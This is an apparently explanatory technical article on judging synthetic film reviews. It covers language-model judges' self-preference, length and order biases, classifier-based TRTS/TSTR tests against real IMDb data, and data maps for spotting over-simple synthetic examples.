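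On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20. This could be partly because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to find, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how difficult they were to judge. The ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, though it fell to 0 in the easiest. However, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct, so the ratio multiplies a small error rate. The practical effect is easier to see on a test of medical advice, where GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 compared with a panel's verdict. Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, while the two Llama 4 models, if anything, scored themselves too low.

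Where no program can check the text, human ratings can serve as the measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people rate each one. The same nine models then rated all the answers. The core of their statistical model is

judge's score = constant + β · (human score) + γ · [own answer] + λ · [answer from the same family]

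where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. The constant differs between judges and absorbs general leniency, and β measures how closely a judge model follows the human ratings. That leaves γ as the bonus for the judge's own work. In their illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so of two answers that people rate at 0.5, the judge model gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

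GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs (a positive γ) and those of other models in their families, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. These biases were small but could still distort comparisons between close models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the size of the bias. The method assumes that people and judge models share any other preferences, such as for long answers. If they don't, γ includes the difference.

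*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten judge models rate selections that they and other models had made. It found no significant self-preference on any criterion after adjusting for the quality of the selections, although the judge models varied a good deal. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge model also rated them highly.

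On this evidence, self-preference ranges from none to a lot across current judge models, so nobody can assume a standard amount and subtract it. There is also reason to expect more of it with film reviews than with maths, since Li, Sun and colleagues found more leakage on subjective questions such as writing than on questions with a definite answer, and writing quality is a highly subjective criterion. If the aim is to resemble IMDb reviews, even a fully deserved high score for quality does not show that the text does so.

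One way to reduce a judge model's bias is to have it reason at length before giving its verdict. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, this clearly reduced undeserved self-preference, especially for maths. It reduced GPT-4's bias towards its student models only slightly, from 17.8 to 15.6 points, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made no difference on simple instructions. Reasoning probably helps most when there is a solution to work out, and less when the judge is scoring something like a film review.

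The other remedy is to take a majority vote of several judge models. When Pombal and colleagues did this with models from five families, accuracy stayed level or improved, and self-preference fell but didn't disappear. Using good judge models mattered more than using different families.

### Machine-written text against human-written text

Most of the experiments on self-preference so far compare models only with other models. If every judge model gives machine-written text an extra half point, that half point cancels out when two chatbots compete. It doesn't cancel when synthetic reviews compete with real ones, because only one side gets it. The gap between the two average scores is then

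gap = (true difference in quality) + m + f

where m is the bonus that judge models in general give to machine writing, and f is the extra bonus from a judge model related to the generator. Comparison with a real baseline cancels neither of them.

The generator and the judge have often learned from much of the same text, and their developers have tuned them towards similar ideas of a good answer. Suppose both have learned that a good review weighs strengths against weaknesses and ends on a measured recommendation. The generator will write that kind of review and the judge will give it a high score, whether or not anyone on IMDb writes like that. This makes the judge less useful than an independent checker, which would make different mistakes, because errors that both models share raise the score.

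There is some direct evidence that m is above zero. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, all three judge models favoured their own summaries most strongly over human-written ones. They also tended to score human summaries below those of other models. The experiment had no human ratings for comparison, though, so the human summaries may have been worse. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judge models favoured AI-written clinical answers over human ones. The preference depended more on length and wording than on any ability to tell who had written the answer. Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, cites evidence that neural search systems rank machine-written text well above equivalent human text, so they may have a similar preference.

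Averaging scores across a panel of judge models does little to reduce a bias they all share. For example, if every judge model overrates synthetic reviews by 0.5 points and the generator's own model adds another 1 point, that model used alone overrates them by 1.5 points. A panel of five that includes it overrates them by 0.5 + 1/5 = 0.7 points. A single unrelated judge model, or a panel of unrelated ones of any size, overrates them by 0.5 points. When the generator is known, it is therefore better to exclude its model than to average its scores with those of other judges.

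Judge models on a panel can also agree because they share a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and judge models rated samples of behaviour from models that also described themselves in a questionnaire. The judge models' ratings matched the self-descriptions in a way that the people's ratings did not. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm didn't explain the match. Adding judges or reversing the order would not have revealed the problem, because all the judge models leaned the same way. Only human ratings of both real and synthetic text can reveal m, and they can also help correct for it.

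The bonus can grow if the judge model helps produce the text. Xu and colleagues' generator learned partly from GPT-4o's ratings, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a judge model to discard low-scoring reviews. Either step favours texts that the judge model scores highly, whether because of their quality or because of its biases. Zhang and colleagues warn that scoring and filtering with language models introduces biases specific to those models. Filtering with one judge model and scoring with an unrelated one avoids some of these biases, but not those the two models share.

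### Length and style

Judge models give longer answers higher scores. In Ansari and colleagues' data, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better and scored 0.59 points higher on a five-point scale. These figures are for answers to the same question scored by the same judge model, adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared. For simulated doctor-patient consultations, the improvement in rank was as much as 3 places.

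Judge models' preference for longer answers is partly legitimate, because completeness was one of the criteria and a longer answer can cover more. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that judge models gave longer answers higher ratings, but the link effectively vanished once they took human ratings into account, so the judge models in their data favoured long answers no more than people did.

Other evidence suggests that some judge models do respond to length itself. In the study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, long clinical answers still scored well after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions, so length can't have raised their scores by making them more complete. In the psychometric study, judge models' ratings of how verbose a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its raw length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, presumably because people call a text verbose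 when it is longer than it needs to be. Length bias also varies between judge models. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of the four models it tested, but not in Skywork.

For film reviews, the direction of the bias depends on the prompt. A generator with a limit of 50 words will produce reviews shorter than many real ones, and a length bias would then favour the real text. The simple remedy is to compare synthetic and real reviews of similar length, one band of lengths at a time, then combine the bands in the proportions of the real corpus. (Cutting all the real reviews to the same length would damage the baseline, since a review that stops in the middle of a sentence deserves a poor mark for coherence.)

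Controlling for length doesn't control for style, and differences in style can be slight. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 simply gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it was a language model and couldn't see the user's surroundings. Neither answer contained a mistake. The human judge preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise found that the style of the answers affects self-preference, as does the data used in the later stages of a judge model's training.

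Researchers can't adjust for style as easily as for length, because nobody has a complete list of the stylistic features that affect judge scores. Rewriting both the real and the synthetic reviews into one neutral style would remove some of these features, but also the roughness characteristic of real reviews.

### Order of presentation

Panickssery and colleagues tested how much the order of two texts matters by running each comparison in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the preference in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5, and 89% for Llama 2. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates are not a guide to current judge models.

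Running both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did, also stops either side from gaining by its position. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a verdict stands if both runs agree or if one of them is a tie, and two contradictory verdicts count as a tie. This doubles the number of judge runs and doesn't recover the information lost in contradictory pairs, so a judge model that reverses its verdict 89% of the time when the order changes leaves a clear result in only 11% of pairs.

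Swapping the order of the texts also does nothing about other biases. A judge model that always picks the longer review would pass the test. When Ansari and colleagues corrected their rankings for position, the average self-preference stayed at 1.22 places.

Scoring one review at a time avoids effects from the order of the texts, but if a rubric has several criteria, their order can also affect the scores. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate coherence and then factual consistency in one reply, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings, so GPT-4 was more or less repeating its first rating. Later ratings were also slightly worse. GPT-3.5's coherence ratings had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the experts' when coherence came first, and 0.368 when it came fourth.

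The writing-quality rubric asks for all four ratings in a single reply, so if the overall mark comes last, it may mostly reflect the others. Asking for each rating in a separate prompt prevents this but takes four times as many calls. Even then, the ratings aren't fully independent, because a judge model that favours a review's style may rate it higher on all four.

### Scores near the top of the scale

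Judge models use only part of the scale they are given. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings from 1 to 100, most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at 90 and 95. Scores below 60 were rare. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, rescaled from 0 to 1, most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0.

Newer judge models still score weak answers generously to some extent. The eight judges in Ansari and colleagues' experiment placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers last or close to last in most rankings, with an average rank of 6.99 out of 8. Yet they gave those answers 16.4 points out of 25 on the rubric, compared with 23.1 for the top model.

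Bunching of scores makes every other bias more important, though it doesn't favour synthetic text by itself. If plausible averages lie within one point of each other, a half-point bonus for machine writing is half the usable range. Bunching also hides differences between good texts, since a review can't score much above a 9 however good it is.

Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed best with experts when it scored each text once on a ten-point scale. With one answer per text, its average rank correlation with experts was 0.339 on a scale from 1 to 5, 0.428 from 1 to 10, and 0.383 from 1 to 100. Averaging ten sampled answers raised the correlation to 0.397 on the five-point scale but lowered it to 0.389 on the ten-point scale. GPT-4 did not spread its scores evenly on any of these scales.

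Asking a judge model to rank texts or choose between two avoids bunched scores, because the model has to place one text below another. But a ranking doesn't show whether the lower-ranked text was slightly worse or unusable. Comparing texts can also increase self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found significantly more of it when judge models compared two texts than when they scored each text alone, possibly because a judge model can identify its own writing more easily with another text beside it. It is therefore even more important to keep the generator and related models off the panel when using comparisons instead of scores.

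## How a classifier trained on real text tests synthetic text

A judge model compares a review with a written description of good writing. A classifier trained on real IMDb reviews instead relies on the words and phrases it has learned to associate with positive and negative reviews. TRTS measures how often this classifier predicts the intended labels of synthetic reviews. Polished grammar raises the TRTS score only if it also makes the sentiment easier to recognise.

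### The procedure

For the film reviews, the steps are:

1. Take real labelled reviews that the generator hasn't seen, and split them into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the training part.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test part. This is the real baseline, TRTR.
4. Run the same classifier on every synthetic review and compare its answers with the intended labels. The share that match is the TRTS score.
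5. Subtract the real baseline from the TRTS score to get the gap.

If the synthetic set has n pairs (x, y), where x is a review and y its intended label, and f is the classifier, then

TRTS = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

gap = TRTS − TRTR

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. The BERT classifier that Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained on real IMDb reviews got 90.7% of held-out real reviews right. If it recovered the intended labels of 1,700 out of 2,000 synthetic reviews, TRTS would be 85% and the gap −5.7 points.

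If the synthetic reviews and their labels had exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, and the gap would be about zero. So the aim is a gap near zero, not the highest possible score. (A score above the baseline means that the synthetic reviews are easier to classify than real ones, which is a problem of its own.)

The gap can also be misleading for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the imitation. A generator sometimes repeats reviews it has memorised, and the classifier will label them unusually accurately if it trained on the same ones, so step 1 keeps their training reviews separate. The mix of classes also affects the gap. If the classifier gets 96% of positive reviews right and 85% of negative ones, it will score 90.5% on a real test set that is half positive and 93.8% on a synthetic set that is 80% positive, even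 if every synthetic review is a perfect imitation. Using the same mix in both sets fixes this. With 2,000 synthetic reviews, chance can easily move a score near 90% by 1.3 points either way, so a one-point gap means very little.

TRTS needs only one training run for any number of candidate datasets, and it also reveals wrong labels. If a bug in the generating program swapped "positive" and "negative", the TRTS score would fall to around 9%, while the quality score wouldn't change. TRTS also classifies each review, so it's easy to find and read the suspicious ones. A TSTR score is a single number for the whole dataset and doesn't show which reviews lowered it.

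TRTS does need more labelled real text than TSTR, because TSTR uses it only for testing and TRTS uses it for training too.

### From images and medical signals to text

Researchers tested generated images this way before the method had a name. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) describes an early case in which researchers wrote a program that added colour to photographs, then gave the results to a classifier trained on real colour photographs. If the classifier still recognised the objects, the added colours were at least good enough to be informative.

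Hyland and colleagues introduced the names TSTR and TRTS in 2017 while working with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to produce examples that a second network misclassifies as real. They were mainly interested in hospital data, but few people can judge a generated heart-rate trace by eye, so they also tried the method on handwritten digits, treating each image as a sequence of 28 rows. The generator received a digit as its label and produced a matching image.

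| Train on | Test on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.991 ± 0.001 |
| Synthetic | Real (TSTR) | 0.975 ± 0.002 |
| Real | Synthetic (TRTS) | 0.988 ± 0.005 |

The TRTS gap is −0.003, which is smaller than the reported variation, so the classifier recognised generated digits about as well as real ones. But training on the generated digits lowered accuracy on real ones by 1.6 points. Even on this easy task, the generated digits were slightly worse as training data than one would expect from TRTS alone.

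Hyland and colleagues regarded TRTS (train on real, test on synthetic) as a test of whether the generator makes convincing examples of each label, provided the classifier is very accurate on real data. They preferred TSTR (train on synthetic, test on real) because mode collapse doesn't lower the TRTS score as it should.

A year later, Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, proposed the same pair of tests for images. They called TSTR "GAN-train" and TRTS "GAN-test", and compared the two with recall and precision. These terms come from search engines, where precision is the share of the results that are relevant and recall is the share of all relevant pages that appear in the results. By analogy, GAN-test measures how many of the generated images are good, and GAN-train measures how much of the variety in the real images the generator covers. (GAN-train depends on quality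 as well, because a classifier can't learn much from bad images.)

One of their results shows why the two tests are more useful together than alone. On a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the real baseline was 69.4%. An older generator called PixelCNN++ scored 27.5% on GAN-test and only 4.8% on GAN-train. Random guessing would score 1%, so many of its images were recognisable, but they were nearly useless for training. Shmelkov and colleagues attributed this to a lack of diversity.

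The comparison with precision slightly overstates what TRTS measures. Measuring precision would require checking that each generated text could plausibly belong to the real corpus, but a sentiment classifier only assigns one of two labels to any text it is given. It would almost certainly label "terrible terrible terrible" as negative, and the text would count as a success if that was the intended label, although it isn't a film review. A high TRTS score therefore shows that the labels are recognisable, but not that the text is realistic.

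Researchers were also using classifiers on generated text by then, mainly for style transfer, or rewriting a sentence to change one property, such as its sentiment, while keeping the rest. *Texar* (2018), a toolkit for text generation, scored rewritten sentences with a ready-made sentiment classifier, as a 2017 study had done. *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (2018) was more careful, training its classifiers on text that the rewriting models hadn't trained on. It first reports their accuracy on real text as 93.2% for sentiment and 92% for the political slant of a comment. When the sentiment classifier scored sentences rewritten to have the opposite sentiment, the paper's method got 87.2% and an earlier method got 80.4%.

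The same paper reports that another model scored only 51% on political slant. The classifier labeled 92% of real comments correctly, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain the low score. A model that copied its input would have scored about 8%, because the classifier would still have detected the original slant. The rewriting therefore either removed most of the slant or reversed it only about half the time.

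For synthetic training data, a good example is a check by Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SYNTHESIZRR*. They wanted to know whether generated texts belonged to the class that the prompt asked for, which they call label preservation. For each of six tasks, they trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a larger relative of BERT, on 80% of the real training set and measured the real baseline on the other 20%. They then ran it on texts from two ways of prompting Llama 2. One prompt gave the model only examples of the task. The other also gave it a retrieved document to work from, such as a product description. The figures for three of the tasks are:

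| Task | Real baseline | Examples only | With a retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of product reviews | 96.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Political bias in news articles | 81.6% | 71.3% | 78.6% |
| Humour in questions about products | 95.5% | 71.7% | 90.7% |

Sentiment was easy for both methods. Humour was much harder, though using a real product as the subject of the jokes seems to have helped a great deal.

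These baselines may be slightly too high. Divekar and Durrett tried different training settings for the classifier, and if they chose the best settings using the same 20% of the data, the classifier had a small advantage on that data that it didn't have on the synthetic texts.

### Real examples in a prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, so a version of TRTS can be run without training anything. Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave a language model real texts with their labels, followed by a synthetic text, and told it to reply with only the label. The score is again the share of answers that match the intended labels. This method needs a handful of labelled texts instead of thousands, but it puts real texts in a prompt, which may not be acceptable if they are private.

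The in-context version needs its own baseline on real text. On IMDb reviews, the language model classified 93.6% of real texts correctly, compared with 90.7% for BERT. On biology abstracts, where the task was to pick one of four fields, the language model scored 77.7% and BERT 91.8%. A synthetic set of abstracts that scored 85% would be about 7 points above the language model's baseline and about 7 points below BERT's.

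The baseline for abstracts is probably low because the language model learned little from the examples. Many abstracts could belong to more than one field, and the correct one depends on how authors usually file such papers. BERT could learn those habits from thousands of real abstracts, but a few examples in a prompt don't show them.

A reverse test by Banayeeanzade and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the examples have little effect. They put synthetic abstracts in the prompt and had the language model classify real ones. It classified 77.8% correctly with real examples in the prompt and 76.8% with examples from the private generation method Aug-PE. Yet Aug-PE's abstracts had almost no connection to their labels, since the BERT classifier recovered those labels only 25.3% of the time, and guessing among four fields would give 25%. Replacing the real examples with these lowered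 accuracy by only one point, so the language model must have been relying mostly on what it had already learned about biology.

In-context TRTS is therefore closer to asking a judge model to check the label than to testing with a classifier trained on real text. It can still catch wrong labels, but its results depend less on the real corpus.

### What a score below the baseline can mean

A score below the baseline often means that **the text doesn't match its intended label**. A generator asked for a negative review may write a balanced one that recommends the film. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* reports an audit in which a model checked each generated course review against its intended labels, such as a negative opinion of the workload. The reviews often mentioned the intended parts of the course but less reliably expressed the intended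 opinion of them, especially in the full corpus. Discarding the reviews with low audit scores improved the training results.

For a task with two classes, it's easy to work out how many wrong labels a gap would imply. Let a be the real baseline and w the share of synthetic texts that express the opposite of their intended label. Suppose the classifier is as accurate on synthetic text as on real text. Then its answer matches the intended label if the text is as intended and the classifier is right, or if the text is the opposite and the classifier is wrong:

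TRTS = (1 − w) · a + w · (1 − a)

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = −w · (2a − 1)

For the humorous product questions, a is 0.955 and the gap for Llama 2 with examples only is −0.238. If wrong labels caused the whole gap, w would be 0.238/0.91, so about 26% of the questions would have the wrong label, for example because Llama 2 tried to be funny and failed. If people read a sample and found only 5% with the wrong label, that would explain less than 5 of the 23.8 points, and the rest would have to come from something else.

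Another possibility is that **the text is unlike anything the classifier trained on**. The label may be clear to a person, but the classifier has never seen it expressed that way. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had language models rewrite hospital notes and wanted to know whether the new versions kept the medical information. They avoided both TRTS and TSTR because a classifier trained on one style and tested on another might do badly even if nothing was missing. Instead, they trained and tested one set of classifiers on the rewritten notes and another set on the originals. The results were about the same on three of the four tasks, including predicting which patients would die in hospital. The classifiers using rewritten notes did worse only at assigning detailed billing codes, where small facts matter.

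Shmelkov and colleagues measured this effect by replacing some of the pixels in real photographs with black or white specks. As the share of replaced pixels rose from 1% to 20%, GAN-test fell from 82% to 15%, but GAN-train barely changed. The classifier trained on clean photographs often failed on specked ones, while the classifier trained on specked photographs learned to ignore the specks. Synthetic data can therefore get a low TRTS score and still be good training data. In synthetic film reviews, headings, bullet points or an opening line such as "Sure, here is a review" might have the same effect as the specks.

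It's also possible that **the classifier is weak**. When Shmelkov and colleagues replaced their neural network with random forests, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, the GAN-test score of the best generator fell from 59.4% to 19.5%, even though the images were no worse. The four generators they compared still ranked in the same order, so a weak classifier may be good enough for choosing between datasets.

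A weak classifier usually lowers the real baseline too, so the gap between the synthetic score and the baseline is a fairer measure than the synthetic score alone. But the baseline is imprecise when few real articles are available to test on. The political bias task had only 516 real training articles, so Divekar and Durrett trained their classifier on about 413 and measured the baseline on about 103. That gives the baseline of 81.6% a margin of error of around 7.5 points either way. The gap of −10.3 points is probably real, but it could easily be half that size or 50% larger.

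The best way to tell these causes apart is to read the texts. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the intended label on 300 of 2,000 synthetic reviews. If its accuracy on real reviews is 90.7%, it would disagree on about 186 even if the synthetic reviews were perfect imitations, so only about 114 disagreements need another explanation. People can relabel a random 100 of the disputed reviews, mixed with 100 undisputed ones, without seeing any of the earlier labels. The undisputed reviews are included because the classifier and the intended label can agree and both be wrong.

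| Readers' labels for the disputed reviews | The classifier on real reviews | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly match the classifier's | Accurate | The text ignores its intended label |
| Mostly match the intended labels | Accurate, and the errors on synthetic text involve features that real reviews lack | The text is unlike the training data |
| Mostly match the intended labels | Inaccurate, with the same kinds of error on real text | The classifier is weak |
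| Readers can't agree | Makes errors on similar real reviews | The reviews are ambiguous, as many real ones are |

A second run can confirm the diagnosis. If unfamiliar formatting seems to be the cause, evaluators can remove the headings and bullet points and run the classifier again. If the classifier seems weak, they can train a better one and see whether the baseline and the TRTS score both rise. Testing with a very different classifier also helps. BERT and the in-context language model both scored close to chance on Aug-PE's abstracts (25.3% and 21.5%), which would be odd if the labels were clear.

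Deleting every disputed review makes the score meaningless if the same classifier does the filtering and the testing, because the remaining reviews will always score 100%. It also removes many reviews that were difficult but correctly labelled, and training a classifier requires such examples.

### Repetition

A TRTS score is an average over separate texts, so, like an average quality score, it can miss a lack of variety. Suppose a generator has collapsed and writes only "I loved this film" for positive reviews and "I hated this film" for negative ones, a thousand times each. The classifier labels all 2,000 correctly, so the TRTS score is 100%, even though the set contains only two distinct sentences. A classifier trained on this set could tell them apart by the single word "loved" and learn nothing about the many other ways people praise a film. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026)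 likewise argues that a collapsed set of generated patents would score well text by text but train a weak classifier.

TRTS detects one kind of collapse. If the generator wrote "I loved this film" regardless of the label in the prompt, half of the intended labels would be wrong and the score would be 50%. But TRTS does not detect a loss of variety within each class. The score can even rise if the generator leaves out the kinds of review that the classifier tends to misclassify.

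Repetition also makes the score look more precise than it is. If 2,000 reviews are 20 templates with 100 near-copies each, the classifier tends to get all the copies of a template right or all of them wrong. The score then has about the same margin of error as a test on 20 reviews. For a score near 90%, that margin is around 13 points instead of 1.3.

Shmelkov and colleagues tested the effect of lost variety directly. They added slight noise to 50,000 real photographs and treated the resulting images as if a generator had produced them. Then they kept a random 5,000. GAN-test was 95% for both sets, but GAN-train fell from 91% for the full set to 80% for the smaller one.

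## What it means when synthetic text is easier to classify than real text

A classifier trained on real text sometimes does better on synthetic text than on held-out real text, which puts the TRTS score above the real baseline. In Divekar and Durrett's label check, this happened mostly when the task was to identify a topic. They prompted two generators, Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude Instant, with only examples of the task.

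| Task | Real baseline | Llama 2 | Claude Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product category of a review (23 classes) | 84.8% | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| Topic of an Indian news headline (10 classes) | 85.2% | 85.9% | 87.4% |
| Topic of a news article (4 classes) | 93.8% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| Sentiment of a product review (2 classes) | 96.6% | 94.8% | 99.6% |

Six of the eight scores are above the baseline, although the gaps of 0.7 points may be noise. The larger gaps mean that the synthetic text differs from real text, but the scores don't show how. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one can apply to the same dataset.

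### Copied training data

Shmelkov and colleagues give a blunt reading for images: if the score is well above the baseline, the generator has memorised its training set.

Copied reviews raise the score only if the classifier was trained on the same reviews, but it is hard to keep the classifier's training data separate from a large language model's. The IMDb collection has been public since 2011, so the language model was probably trained on all of it.

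It also takes a lot of copying to produce a large gap. Suppose the classifier gets every copied review right and 90.6% of the others. If a share m of the synthetic set consists of copies, then

gap = m · (1 − 0.906)

A TRTS score of 97% is 6.4 points above the baseline. For copying to explain that gap, m would have to be 68%, and copying on that scale would be easy to find.

An evaluator can check for copying by finding each synthetic review's nearest neighbour, the most similar review in the classifier's training set. Some similarity is normal, so the evaluator also needs to know how close real reviews are to one another. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, made this comparison for generated images of simulated injuries. They measured the distance from each real training image to its nearest real neighbour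 and recorded the cutoffs for the closest 1%, 5% and 10%. Without copying, about the same shares of generated images should fall within those cutoffs. For one generator, StyleGAN2, the shares were 3.1%, 13.3% and 19.9%, which suggests that it had copied some of its training images.

The evaluator can then delete the near-copies and calculate TRTS again. If the gap remains, copying didn't cause it. Reading the closest pairs before deleting any is worthwhile, since two people can both write "I loved this film" without either copying the other.

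### Cleaner labels

Real text may be harder to classify because some of its labels are wrong. IMDb labels come from reviewers' star ratings, so a glowing review is labeled negative if its writer clicked one star by mistake. If the classifier labels that review positive, the prediction counts as an error in the real-text baseline.

Suppose the classifier recognises the true sentiment of 95% of reviews, but 5% of the real labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy on real reviews is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. On synthetic reviews that are just as difficult but have perfect labels, it would score 95%. Wrong labels in the real data would account for the entire 4.5-point gap.

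An evaluator can test whether cleaner labels explain the accuracy gap between synthetic and real reviews by having people relabel a random sample of both, without seeing the existing labels or knowing which reviews are synthetic. The evaluator then recalculates the classifier's accuracy on each type of review using the new labels. If cleaner labels caused the gap, it should mostly disappear.

The readers need a "can't tell" option, and each review needs several readers, because people often disagree about real reviews. In a crowdsourced study by Li and colleagues, about seven people labelled each of 100 real IMDb reviews. On average, 76% of them chose the more popular label, while random labelling would have produced about 66%. Some workers were probably careless, even though the study excluded anyone who failed an attention check, but some reviews must also have been hard to classify.

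### A narrower range of topics

The synthetic set may leave out the kinds of text that the classifier often gets wrong. In Divekar and Durrett's data, 8,000 real product reviews named 3,943 different organisations, while 8,000 reviews that Llama 2 wrote from examples alone named only 480. A film-review generator might similarly write mostly about dramas and rarely about horror, where "disturbing" can be praise.

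The check is to give the real test set the same mix of topics as the synthetic set. For example:

| Genre | Classifier's accuracy on real reviews | Share of real reviews | Share of synthetic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 93% | 40% | 70% |
| Comedy | 91% | 30% | 25% |
| Horror | 87% | 30% | 5% |

With the real mix of genres, the baseline is 90.6%. With the synthetic mix, it rises to 92.2%. If the synthetic reviews score 97%, the choice of genres explains 1.6 points of the gap and leaves 4.8 unexplained. (The missing horror reviews are still a defect in the dataset, of course. The calculation only shows how much they affect the score.)

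Length needs the same treatment. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 language models write exam questions based on documents, and most of the questions were longer than those written by people. Longer questions tended to be easier. At the extreme, every model tested answered nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's questions correctly. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail steers a model towards the answer. Longer film reviews could well be harder to classify, because they have more room for plot summary and second thoughts. Comparing synthetic and real reviews of similar length avoids having to guess the direction of the effect.

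### Examples that are too plain

Banayeeanzade and colleagues interpret a high TRTS score as a sign of over-simplicity, meaning that the synthetic examples' labels are too obvious. Such a set has few of the mixed or borderline cases that make real text hard to classify.

If the gap remains after the checks for copying, labels, topic and length, the most likely explanation is that the synthetic text is too simple. The evaluator can test this more directly by asking readers to mark which reviews contain both praise and complaint, or by counting the reviews that the classifier labels with low confidence, such as those where it gives neither sentiment a probability above 80%. A synthetic set that is too simple will have fewer of both kinds of review than a real one.

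Synthetic reviews can be easier to classify than real ones because the generator is given a label first and writes a text to fit it. A real reviewer watches a film, writes about it and picks a number of stars, and the label comes from the stars. The IMDb dataset labels reviews with seven or more stars out of ten as positive and those with four or fewer as negative, and leaves out the rest. This removes the most lukewarm reviews, but someone who gives a film seven stars may still spend half the review on its flaws.

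The natural response to "write a positive review" is a clear example of one, which is hard to mistake for a negative review. Real reviews that give a film at least seven stars include grudging and mixed ones. Starting from the label would be harmless if the generator sampled from all of these reviews, because grudging and mixed ones would then be as common in the synthetic text as they are on the site.

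The wording of the prompt can also make synthetic text easier to classify. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for "a highly polar review". Divekar and Durrett described each class in words meant to make the classes easy to separate. Both are reasonable ways to avoid wrong labels, but they also discourage borderline cases.

Instruction tuning probably has the same effect. It rewards a model for doing what the prompt asks, and a gushing review satisfies a request for a positive one more obviously than a half-hearted review does. After enough training, the model becomes unlikely to write the half-hearted review. Base models keep more variety, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues found them harder to keep stable.

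Synthetic reviews sometimes contain complaints. In one of Llama 2's product reviews, a happy owner of an external drive says that the instructions weren't very clear, a complaint that could apply to almost any product. A real review of some headphones from the same study is more specific. It says that the bass is decent and that the highs were a bit soft until a tweak to the equaliser fixed them.

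### Data maps

A TRTS score can't show whether a dataset lacks difficult examples or merely has fewer errors. A data map gives each example its own position. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced the method for text that people had written. They train a classifier on a dataset for several passes, called epochs, and after each one they record the probability p that the classifier gives to the example's own label. Over E epochs, this gives two numbers:

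confidence = (1/E) · Σₑ pₑ

variability = √( (1/E) · Σₑ (pₑ − confidence)² )

Confidence is the average probability, and variability is its standard deviation, or how much it moves around during training. Here is how three film reviews, all labelled positive, might behave over six epochs:

| Review | Probability of "positive" after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
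| "A triumph from start to finish" | 0.90, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| "Nearly walked out twice, but that last scene" | 0.40, 0.75, 0.35, 0.80, 0.45, 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Ambiguous |
| "No plot, terrible acting, avoid" | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

The last review probably has the wrong label. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard-to-learn examples were often mislabeled. They also found far fewer of them in WinoGrande, a common-sense test whose labels people had rigorously checked, than in a larger dataset called SNLI. So an empty hard-to-learn region on a map may mean the labels are clean, while a shortage of ambiguous examples is better evidence that the data is too simple. Most examples in the real datasets were easy too, so the important comparison is whether a synthetic set has fewer difficult examples than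 the real set it replaces.

Divekar and Durrett made data maps for the product-category task, using 8,000 reviews from each source and a small classifier, DistilBERT. The reviews that Llama 2 wrote from examples alone clustered in the easy-to-learn region. The real reviews and those that Llama 2 wrote with a retrieved product description in the prompt included more ambiguous cases. The easy set scored 88.1% on TRTS against a baseline of 84.8%, but a classifier trained on it classified only 68.6% of real reviews correctly, compared with 81.5% after training on real ones.

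The reviews with retrieved descriptions had a TRTS score of 72.1%, well below the baseline. Some of their ambiguity may therefore come from wrong labels rather than naturally difficult cases.

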